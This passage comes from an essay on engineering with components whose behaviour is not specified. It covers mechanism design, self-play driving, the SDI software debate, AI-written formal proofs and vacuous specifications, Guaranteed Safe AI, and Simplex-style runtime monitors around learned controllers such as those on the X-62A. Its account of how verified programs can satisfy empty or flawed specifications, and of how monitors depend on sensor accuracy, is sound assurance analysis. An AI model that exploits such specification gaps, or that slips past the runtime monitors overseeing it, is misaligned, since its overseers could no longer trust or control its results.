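Even when nobody can dictate what the parts do, a designer may be able to influence them. Feiler and colleagues proposed research on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result. In one simple auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three users want the same slice of network capacity, worth 10, 7 and 4 to them. If all bid honestly, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would not have lowered that price, and bidding 6 would have lost the auction. Nobody gains by lying, so the capacity goes to the user who values it most, even though the designer never knew the values.

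In 2006 the method could handle competition for bandwidth, but not yet a case in which some users also wanted privacy and others wanted spare copies of their data. Another limit is that the designer fixes the rules in advance, though the system may last for decades.

In *Emergent Engineering* (2019), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, generalises the idea. He argues that classical engineers make components as faultless and predictable as they can, whereas the components of an economy or an immune system adapt and often fail. He advises engineers to change the incentives of such components and to aim for good average results. His examples are auctions, brain implants and vaccines. A vaccine supplies very little protection itself but provokes the immune system into producing the rest, and nobody specifies each cell's response. But regulators do specify what a vaccine must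 achieve, and they license it only after trials. Vaccines are therefore good evidence that people can use a mechanism they did not specify, but weaker evidence that they can do without specifying the result.

Feiler and colleagues also wanted computers to do some of the designing. In what they called digital evolution, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with an objective function, and makes new candidates by altering the better ones or combining their parts. Software testers had already used related searches, scoring each set of tests by the share of a program's branches it reached. People tend to choose designs that are modular and easy to understand. An automated search might find good designs that are neither, so engineers may not understand the design it selects.

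Adrian Thompson, a British researcher whose later work they cite, had shown both sides of this in 1996. He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit worked and was remarkably small. But some of the cells it needed had no wired connection to the rest, and it performed worse when he moved it to another part of the chip. It relied on physical quirks that no designer would have thought of using.

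### Evolutionary engineering, step by step

In Bar-Yam's proposal, people design the components, and selection acts on what they build. Managers first set simple rules for a competition and a measure of performance, without prescribing the solution. Several small teams then design alternative versions of one component, working separately so that they don't all copy the same idea. The component is simple enough for each team to design with conventional methods. The managers install a new version in one place beside the old one, while the rest of the system stays unchanged. If the new version does better in real work, its users keep it and others may adopt it. The load shifts to the new version gradually, and the old one stays available for longer than strictly necessary.

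Bar-Yam explains how this could work in air traffic control, where controllers can veto any change they consider unsafe. Controllers already have a safe way to introduce an untested component when they train a new colleague. The trainee directs traffic while a supervisor watches and can take over. Bar-Yam would do the same with equipment. Two experienced controllers would work at paired stations, one using the new display and the other using the old display, with the power to override. They could find out whether colour helps or distracts, or whether the old sweeping screen had kept people alert, in heavy and light traffic, by day and night and in bad weather. Managers would count near misses, since accidents are far too rare to compare.

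Near misses may also be too rare. Suppose a station has one per 10,000 hours with the old display and that a new display halves the rate. To have about a four-in-five chance of confirming the improvement, the managers need roughly 250,000 hours with the new display, enough for 25 near misses at the old rate. One station running day and night would take 28 years, and 100 stations would take less than four months. Using 100 stations provides enough data quickly, but it puts the new display in 100 places before anyone knows that it is safer. The override is therefore essential, and it works only if the second controller notices the danger in time.

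The pace of adoption creates a similar difficulty. A new version that spreads too fast may take over before anyone has seen it in rare but important conditions, but the system hardly improves if new versions spread too slowly. Once one version dominates, it tends to shut out later ones, so Bar-Yam suggests requiring new variants at a set rate. He admits that nobody yet has simple guidelines for the right balance.

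Paired stations would also need up to twice as many controllers. Bar-Yam answers that the failed modernisation had already cost billions. That is a fair point about money, but a country short of controllers could not staff the stations quickly. The bigger weakness is that he reports no trial of the paired stations. He was working on the Air Force's air operations centre with Norman and Kuras, whose account of the centre supports his view of the problem but does not show that his solution works.

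### Software learned from data

Machine learning has provided much better evidence for step 6. A training algorithm can adjust a network millions of times automatically, whereas a team that follows Bar-Yam has to build and try every variant.

In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described a change from Software 1.0, in which a programmer writes the program, to Software 2.0, in which a training algorithm finds it. His main argument was that for many real problems, people can collect examples of the behaviour they want far more easily than they can write a program that produces it. He acknowledged that developers might have to choose between a model they understood, which was right 90% of the time, and one they did not, which was right 99% of the time.

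In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision into programs. These programs did well at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that people still supplied much of the ingenuity, for example by designing networks suited to images and by preparing the data. Both descriptions were accurate, but large language models have since strengthened Sutton's case considerably. His examples, however, are about performance, mostly in areas such as chess where failure does little harm.

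Driving is a harder test. In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers driving software that, according to its release notes, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips. This shows that a company could delete the rules and still sell the product, but not that the cars drove better.

Hand-written rules had recently outperformed learned planners in direct comparisons. Daniel Dauner and colleagues won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic, with a planner that relied mainly on such rules. It considered a few paths along the lane at different speeds, predicted what would happen on each, and took the one with the best score. Planners trained to imitate human drivers did worse when they had to control the simulated car, partly because a small error could take them into situations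 missing from the recordings.

### Learning to drive by self-play

Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple left out the human examples altogether in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). In self-play, a network learns by acting among copies of itself, as programs had already done in Go. The researchers built a simulator called Gigaflow and used one network to control all the traffic in it. They gave each road user a destination, a size and a way of handling, and varied how much each type of reward counted, so that some copies drove cautiously and others aggressively. In much simplified form:

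reward = progress towards the destination − penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh movements

An untrained network crashes constantly. The other cars run copies of the same network, so as it learns from the reward, the traffic around each car improves too, and the cars start to meet situations that arise only among competent drivers. A car trained by self-play has caused many near-crashes and learned how to get out of them, whereas a car trained by imitation has seen few, because people avoid them.

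Gigaflow could simulate 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the training covered 1.6 billion kilometres. Although the network was trained without any data from human driving, it achieved the best results so far on three benchmarks that other groups had built: nuPlan, the CARLA simulator, and one that uses Waymo's recordings. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

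Nobody had programmed the network to merge, give way or overtake, or shown it anyone doing so. This is about as clear a demonstration of step 6 as engineers have produced, and it answers the objection that learned drivers can only copy people. However, the researchers did specify a good deal about driving, because they wrote the reward, the maps and the physics of the cars.

The results also apply only to simulated roads. The network received the positions of lanes and other road users directly, so it never had to find a cyclist in a camera image. The 17.5-year figure comes from traffic made up of copies of the same network, which are probably easier to predict than unfamiliar drivers. In tests based on recordings, the other road users follow the recording or a simple model, and react to the car only in limited ways. A simulator would reproduce the queue for remote help that built up during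 San Francisco's blackout only if someone had thought to include the remote staff.

### Who chooses the measure

Every method described here needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. Ellerman makes this point in *Parallel Experimentation* about experiments that run side by side, which need a common goal and someone to compare their results. Part of the specification declared impossible in step 5 is therefore still needed, in the form of a test. Feiler and colleagues recognised this problem and asked whether anyone could easily write the objective functions for their searches. One answer they suggested was to use tests that users can understand as part or all of the specification.

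The surest way to reduce near misses is to keep aircraft on the ground, so the managers would have to count delays as well as near misses, and then decide how many minutes of delay one near miss is worth. Airlines and controllers would disagree about that figure, just as they would have disagreed about a written requirement. An objective may also reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

Advocates can fairly reply that a test is much easier to write than a design, as with the network that predicts where a cyclist will go. People can also recognise good behaviour they could not have described, and they can revise a measure once they see what behaviour it produces. A market does not need a single measure, because each buyer applies their own.

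These replies support a weaker form of the argument, in which nobody has to specify how the system will achieve its results but somebody still has to say what counts as a good one. The appeal to markets also leaves out people who are affected by the system but do not choose it. A passenger can switch to another taxi company, but a fire crew stuck behind a stalled taxi has no say in which software stays in use. Public authorities would have to include the crew's interests in the measure of a good result, which they can do only if they have foreseen the problem or seen it happen.

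### Paying for knowledge with failures

Selection works by eliminating failures. In nature the unsuccessful variants die, and a market eliminates bad products after people have bought them. Bar-Yam's safeguards are meant to reduce the harm such failures do. Besides the override, he recommends trying variants in simulation first, which he compares to the way the immune system rapidly improves its antibodies in special centres before relying on them. Self-play takes this approach furthest, since a simulated crash uses only a tiny amount of computing. Real failures come later, when the car meets something that the simulator left out.

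The approach therefore works best where feedback is quick and failures are small and reversible. It is less well suited to rare disasters. A test in ordinary operation can run for years without a city-wide blackout, and until one happens, a variant that copes badly with blackouts will perform as well as any other.

Systems built with machine learning also tend to lack one of Bar-Yam's safeguards, which was to keep several versions of a component in service together. He called this the opposite of standardisation. Feiler and colleagues likewise listed the danger of monocultures among the lessons of ecology. A company may compare thousands of variants of a driving network during development, but if it installs the best one in every car, the fleet has no variety. Running three or four versions in one fleet would make it less likely that every car stalls in the same way at the same time. However,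 the company would have to test and maintain all of them, and on most days some passengers would ride in cars running a version that the company knew was not its best.

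## The case that unspecified behaviour cannot be trusted

Selection is a poor way to improve a system that may have to work perfectly on its first real use. In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was supposed to join satellites, radars and weapons into a shield against a Soviet attack. As Adams explains in the 1990 thesis *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, the shield might have had to pick out tens of thousands of warheads among hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes. Software would have had to make most of the decisions.

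David Parnas, whose rule for dividing programs into modules is part of the conventional method, sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon about this software. He resigned in June 1985, and with his letter he sent eight short essays, which journals soon reprinted as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this system. He did not object to defence work in general, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

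### Small changes with large effects

Parnas began by contrasting software with the products of older engineering, such as bridges and amplifiers. Continuous mathematics describes those products well, so within their normal range a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If a beam bends by 5 millimetres under 10 tonnes and by 6 under 12, engineers don't need to test it under 11.

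A program can behave very differently outside the range in which it was tested. Suppose a tracking program numbers the objects it sees with a counter that runs from 0 to 65,535 and then starts again. Tests with 1,000 and 60,000 objects both succeed, because the fault appears only at object 65,537, which gets the same number as the first object and is confused with it.

Computer chips also work in discrete steps, but engineers build them from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has little such repetition. Parnas recommended building programs from small modules and analysing them with logic in place of calculus, but he thought neither remedy was enough. The modules interact in more ways than a person can follow, and the logical formula describing a program is often harder to understand than the program itself.

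Kuhn and colleagues' later findings make the number of possible states seem less of a problem, but testers still have to know which conditions to vary, and nobody knew that for missile defence.

### Why nobody could trust the shield

Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about the targets, which programmers use to decide, for example, how often to take a reading and how to filter out noise. The Soviet Union controlled the facts behind those assumptions and could change some of them on the day of an attack. It could also destroy parts of the network. Parnas had seen software cope with failed equipment only under four conditions, none of which a nuclear attack would meet: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

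Engineers normally make up for such ignorance by testing. They test even minor changes to an aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights that resemble combat, and some errors still appear only in battle. No comparable test of SDI was possible short of a nuclear war.

When tests miss something, programmers repair the software in use, but a war lasting minutes would leave no time for this. Programmers have flown to Navy ships by helicopter to make such repairs, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

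That left mathematical proof, which can in principle cover cases that nobody has tried. But a proof compares a program with a specification, and the information needed for a trustworthy specification was missing because, as before, it depended on Soviet weapons and tactics. Each difficulty ruled out a remedy for another. Together they supported the conclusion that even if the software happened to be correct, nobody could be confident that it was.

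Parnas did not expect better methods to change this within 20 years. Since 1977 he had been helping to rebuild a Navy program using the best methods academics could offer. The work was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. The project showed that engineers could write precise requirements for military software, but that they could do it well only after building something similar. Nobody had built anything like SDI.

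### Heuristic programs and trained networks

Some SDI officials hoped that artificial intelligence would help. Parnas objected to heuristic programming, though not to programs that solved hard problems by ordinary analysis. In heuristic programming, developers asked human experts for their rules of thumb, turned these into code, and added another rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle. The experts' rules proved inconsistent and incomplete, and the resulting programs were hard to predict. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He had read that the standard success story, a program that configured VAX computers, had become a nightmare to maintain. He also doubted that there were any experts on telling warheads from decoys in flight.

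This objection would apply to a heuristic program in a bank, where there is plenty of time to test and repair it. The developers have patched the program for the cases they met, but they have no general explanation of why it should handle the others.

Trained networks escape part of it. They do not depend on rules that experts recite, and the success of self-play in simulated traffic shows that a network can become skilled with no expert at all. Most networks are also continuous functions of their inputs, so Parnas's contrast might even seem to favour them over ordinary programs. But continuity is useful to an engineer only if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change:

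|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y|

Suppose the output is a score between 0 and 1. If K is 2, changing the input by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.02. If K is 10,000, the limit is 100, which rules out nothing because the score can't change by more than 1. Ordinary training does not keep K small. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made networks misidentify objects in photographs by altering the images too slightly for people to notice. The action based on a score can also change abruptly. A car that brakes for a pedestrian only when the score passes 0.5 will brake at 0.501 but not at 0.499.

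Of Parnas's arguments, the one about trial and error applies best to neural networks. When a network fails, engineers usually collect more examples of the failure and retrain it, much as heuristic programmers added a rule. They can measure how often the new version fails on data like its training data, and researchers can prove some properties of small networks. But a failure rate does not identify which inputs will cause failures, and it may not hold for a decoy that nobody has built yet. Parnas's warning therefore still applies to individual failures, and also to the failure rate when conditions differ from those in the training data.

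### John McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that SDI's critics had no basis in computer science for the authority they claimed. In a letter of July 1985, McCarthy (1985) offered AT&T's telephone-switching program as a counterexample. He said it had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and that it had worked as soon as AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle". His figures were rough, as McCarthy's *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts filed three days earlier, gives the same program a length of about 10 million.

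In his *Statement on SDI* (1985), written in August, McCarthy denied that any principle of computer science limits how many correct lines people can write. He argued that engineers could prove parts of the program correct by computer and simulate battles more demanding than a real one. He added that nobody could yet say how hard the programming would be, because nobody had decided which weapons the system would use. In a later *Statement on SDI* (1985), he said that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, which left room to spend more on software. He acknowledged that his impression of these failures came from newspapers, and proposed a proper survey.

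In Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an early email digest, Parnas replied that McCarthy was criticising essays he had not read. Parnas said he had never claimed that nobody could write the program, only that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged" or that its specification was right. This is a better argument than the claim that the program is impossible, but it is narrower than some of Parnas's own language. His introduction offered to explain why many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built", so McCarthy had some excuse for thinking that Parnas was claiming impossibility.

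Part of the dispute was about feasibility, particularly whether simulation could replace realistic tests. The same digest carried a good example on McCarthy's side. Martin Moore had written software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys missiles when they threaten populated areas. He judged the risk of failure acceptably low, even though nobody could test it fully without destroying missiles. But its engineers knew the missiles, and no enemy was trying to deceive them.

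The telephone example was weaker than it looked. Adams quotes designers and maintainers at AT&T's Bell Labs, who told Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that SDI lacked the telephone system's heavy daily use, predictable environment, stable requirements and mild consequences of failure.

Parnas had the better evidence on feasibility, and the panel he had left largely agreed with him. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August 1985, reported in Neumann's digest that they accepted Parnas's view that existing techniques could not produce the software the original plan required, even with help from AI, automatic programming and proofs. They hoped to change the plan until the problem became solvable, and they thought reliability was one of the requirements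 they could relax.

The rest of the dispute was about how much trust the shield needed. McCarthy thought a defence could deter an attack without being perfect. McCarthy (1987) argued in a letter to a student newspaper that no strategy offered perfect safety, and that any errors left after good testing were unlikely to show up in a single attack. This assumes that the attack would resemble the tests. Frederick Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, believed that engineers could build the system, and asked how good was good enough. In Adams's example, a shield that stops 99.9% of 10,000 missiles lets ten through. Parnas answered that the shield could not be good enough unless people knew how good it was.

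Each position makes sense for a different kind of shield. If the United States had kept its own missiles, even an uncertain defence might have made an attacker hesitate. But Reagan had promised a shield that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the country would have had to trust it enough to give up deterrence. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that the country never could, because nobody could verify the software by actual use. The United States abandoned the full plan after the Cold War, so no one tested either view.

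### Proofs of larger programs

In 1985 the only proofs Parnas had seen were of programs "well under 500 lines" that did easily defined mathematical tasks. Two projects have since gone far beyond that. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves their behaviour. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers, including CompCert, with randomly generated programs. They found errors in all of them, but after about six years of processor time they had found no incorrect translation in the part of CompCert covered by the proof.

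In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof has some 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code, and took around 20 person-years.

These projects show that proofs can work for more than toy programs. Unlike SDI, they had a stable account of correct behaviour. The compiler's developers could use the definition of C, and seL4's could decide for themselves what their system should do, which they specified in about 4,900 lines. Both proofs are conditional on the processor working as described, and the original seL4 proof also assumed a correct compiler.

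### Proofs written by AI

Few companies can spend 20 person-years on 8,700 lines of code, but language models may greatly reduce the work that proofs take. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The specification states what can be assumed about a function's inputs and what must be true of its output. A separate checker accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Each model normally had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

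In Dafny, and in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, an automatic solver does much of the reasoning and the model supplies hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, later compared the languages on the same 77 classical algorithms, because the mix of tasks in earlier benchmarks had differed from language to language.

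| Result | Dafny | Rust with Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, same algorithms in each language | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The order of the languages is the same in each row, but the low figures for Lean soon went out of date. The nine models in the 2025 study together solved 8.1% of 161 Lean tasks from a benchmark called CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the CLEVER tasks to agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the agents had search tools and could work on a proof over many cycles, and the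 second figure leaves out faulty tasks.

Models have also become good at an easier job, restoring missing hints in existing Dafny programs. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, notes that this does not test whether a model can repair a specification or build a proof across a whole repository. Most of the vericoding tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Most of these programs would therefore have counted as small even in 1985, but their proofs now require little human work.

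### The specification remains the weak point

Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, all written by people for short programming exercises, were arguably wrong. This is a much more serious problem than the benchmark's difficulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example of how such errors happen. A language model wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification strong. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no element that could break either rule. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if, and only if, it is in both lists:

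x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

A proof checker would have been right to accept the useless program under the first version of the specification. Researchers found the gap by slightly changing correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered ones. This method requires someone to know the correct outputs, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

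A program can also be called "verified" when very little about it has been proved. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a recent model to reproduce another group's method for generating verified code. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the output should be. For these, Dafny had checked matters such as whether the program would finish, but had proved nothing general about its answers. Vempaty and colleagues object to a single success rate that counts these programs together with those whose output was specified. They do not blame the method, because its prompts never asked for a statement of the expected output.

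Their own system required every proof to refer to a separately written specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. An obvious possible cause is a specification that does not match the request, though some of the failures could have other causes, such as a faulty test. Writing about automatic programming, Parnas likewise noted that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs.

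### Guaranteed Safe AI

So far the specifications have concerned values inside a computer. A requirement that a taxi must not block a fire engine is about streets, and nobody can prove anything about streets without first describing them mathematically. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues took up this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They proposed that an AI system should come with a guarantee built from a world model, which describes how its surroundings respond to what it does, a safety specification, which says what must not happen, and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the model. One form of the guarantee is a limit on the probability of harm:

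P(harm | system, world model) ≤ ε

The specification for a much simplified driverless car is that it must never hit a stationary object. Its world model assumes that the brakes act within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, the car travels up to 5 metres before the brakes act and up to 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while they do. The verifier can therefore prove that a car moving at that speed or less will not hit an object if it starts to brake 16 metres away. The proof also covers better brakes, because the model assumes the worst case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this kind of deliberate pessimism wherever it is feasible. But on ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, the stopping distance is up to 55 metres. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply there because the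 model's assumption about braking is false.

A guarantee can also use several world models. Suppose engineers give a 90% weight to a model in which the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% weight to one in which it is 5%. The combined chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. Most of that comes from the model they consider less likely, so the result depends heavily on that model's weight, which no proof can supply.

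A neural network could produce a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof without analysing how the network works. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the recent results on code suggest that AI systems are becoming good at finding proofs.

Critics mostly object to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof concerns the symbols in a model, and that nobody has models detailed enough to deal with the most serious threats, which can require predicting, for example, what a new DNA sequence will do in a human body. Even a good model would need accurate data about the current state of the world, and people would have to keep inspecting the real system to check that it still matched the model. Some supporters of verified models accept part of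 this. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) concludes that when a verified program reproduces the declared rules of an environment exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception. The car's proof, for instance, assumes that its sensors have detected the object.

The specification can also omit a requirement that matters. A taxi that never moves satisfies the rule about stationary objects, but it may be blocking a fire engine. The specification therefore has to cover delays to fire engines, and the world model has to include whatever might cause them.

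*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates some of these objections, arguing that a world model need not be complete and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should keep refining their models as they act, measure the models' errors, and detect when behaviour departs from the specification. These answers are reasonable for a braking system, where a few quantities matter and engineers can set cautious limits on each, but much less convincing for a city. A model of San Francisco that left out the remote staff and the emergency hotline would have given false assurance about the blackout, while one that allowed for every possible delay might have kept every taxi off the road.

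The largest programme based on these ideas has since changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set up Safeguarded AI with Dalrymple as its director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, in late 2025 the agency moved away from its original plan for the programme's machine-learning work and put more effort into mathematical tools. It has also made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, calls for an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified software and other products. Software is a more promising subject for proofs than a city, because engineers can state many of its security requirements precisely and a program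 is already a mathematical object.

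## The case for enclosing learned parts in specified limits

Engineers don't have to prove anything about a neural network if a simpler program can always take over before the network does harm. Many engineers who accept Parnas's objections to unspecified behaviour still want to use learned components, so they compromise. They leave the learned part unspecified, but specify and verify the conditions in which it may run, the limits it must stay within, and the mechanism that intervenes near a limit.

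Engineers have long set such limits around people, whose behaviour nobody can verify either. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient who can press a button for more morphine after an operation. Nobody can prove that the patient will press it sensibly, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

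### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls his approach "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. In his example, engineers have proved that a slow program sorts any list correctly, but cannot prove the same of a much faster one. They let the fast program reorder the list only through a small verified routine that cannot add, change or delete an item. When the fast program finishes, the routine checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while Sha's slow program, a bubble sort, can take 500 billion. The final list is always sorted correctly, however the fast program works, and it usually arrives quickly.

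A command to a car or an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to, which is easier. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is the classic form of runtime assurance. A monitor switches between a complex controller, which may be a neural network, and a simple verified controller that serves as the fallback.

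The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. At every time step, the monitor calculates where the complex controller's command could take the system before the next check. If every possible result lies inside the region, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. A system that starts inside the region stays there, because the monitor blocks any command that might take it outside and the fallback keeps it inside.

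The system must stay in states from which the fallback can keep it safe. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash. To find the recoverable states, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that is above zero in every unsafe state and cannot rise from below zero to above it while the fallback is in control. Every state where the function is below zero is therefore recoverable, and this can be established without simulating each one.

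Sha says engineers must still verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that the fallback runs in time, and that it works despite whatever faults they have assumed. Timing is easy to neglect, and Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

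Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller was meant to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary could stabilise. Sha trusts the old control laws because they are simple, mature and well understood. He does not claim that anyone had proved them safe, so even this model case depends partly on the 747's operating record.

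### A monitor for a car's brakes

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback does nothing except brake in a straight line. The brakes take up to 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car needs this much room to stop:

distance = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The monitor has to act before the clear distance ahead falls below 43.3 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be 45.3 metres. While the clear distance is greater than that, the network can control the car without intervention, and nobody needs to know why it set a particular speed.

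Now suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres. Ignoring the gap between checks, a monitor that brakes at a reading of 43.3 metres will brake when the object is actually 38.3 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond, leaving 28.3 metres to slow down. It hits the object at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 28.3) = 7.7 metres per second, or about 28 km/h, even though nothing is wrong with the proof or the brakes.

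Engineers can add the 5 metres to the threshold, which brings it to 50.3 metres, but they need to know that 5 metres is the largest possible error. If the car's camera fails to detect a parked trailer, the monitor may treat the road as clear for hundreds of metres. Cameras usually rely on a neural network to recognise objects, so the guarantee may depend on a distance supplied by a learned component that nobody can verify.

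One remedy is a separate radar or laser sensor that measures distance without recognising the object. Such sensors sometimes react to spray or steam, and a car that brakes hard for a cloud of steam may cause the driver behind to crash. A larger safety margin has a similar drawback, since it makes the car brake earlier and more often.

### Learned controllers in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Learned controllers flew it 12 times against simulated opponents in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the total had reached 21 flights by September 2023, when the aircraft also flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) writes that the two aircraft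 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in these mock dogfights.

The engineers kept the original flight-control computer and ran the experimental software alongside it, as Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* explains. According to The Air Current, a separate safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the school did not change it when it installed the learned controllers. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said no flight carried more risk than normal flying in an F-16, although the school was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots".

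The main practical benefit was speed. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. An official told AFRL that the safety system let engineers fly a controller, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Under the conventional method, they would have had to trace and retest each change before the next flight.

Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to use the switch that disconnects the AI during the dogfights. This is good news but limited evidence. Kohler does not say how often the automatic system intervened, which would show how close the learned controllers came to the limits. There were also only 21 flights, and the last line of defence was a highly trained test pilot rather than a simple, verified system. The limits need wide margins because an automatic intervention takes time to work. Gray said that for a moment things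 still look as if they are going wrong, and then they slowly improve.

Thomas (2024) describes the protections for neural networks that flew the XQ-58A, a military drone with no safety pilot on board. One mechanism clipped the network's commands to a permitted range, and another disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The developers had also trained the network in simulation to stay within those limits. This training is useful but is not part of the enclosure, because it depends on the network having learned the right behaviour.

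In continued work on the X-62A, a learned controller used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A parallel programme tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft inside limits set by its users. Kohler gives no figures for how well the rules worked.

### Sharing control near a limit

A system that takes control abruptly may interrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother method on the X-62A. Their program, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a fallback:

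command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = e^(−βh), for h ≥ 0

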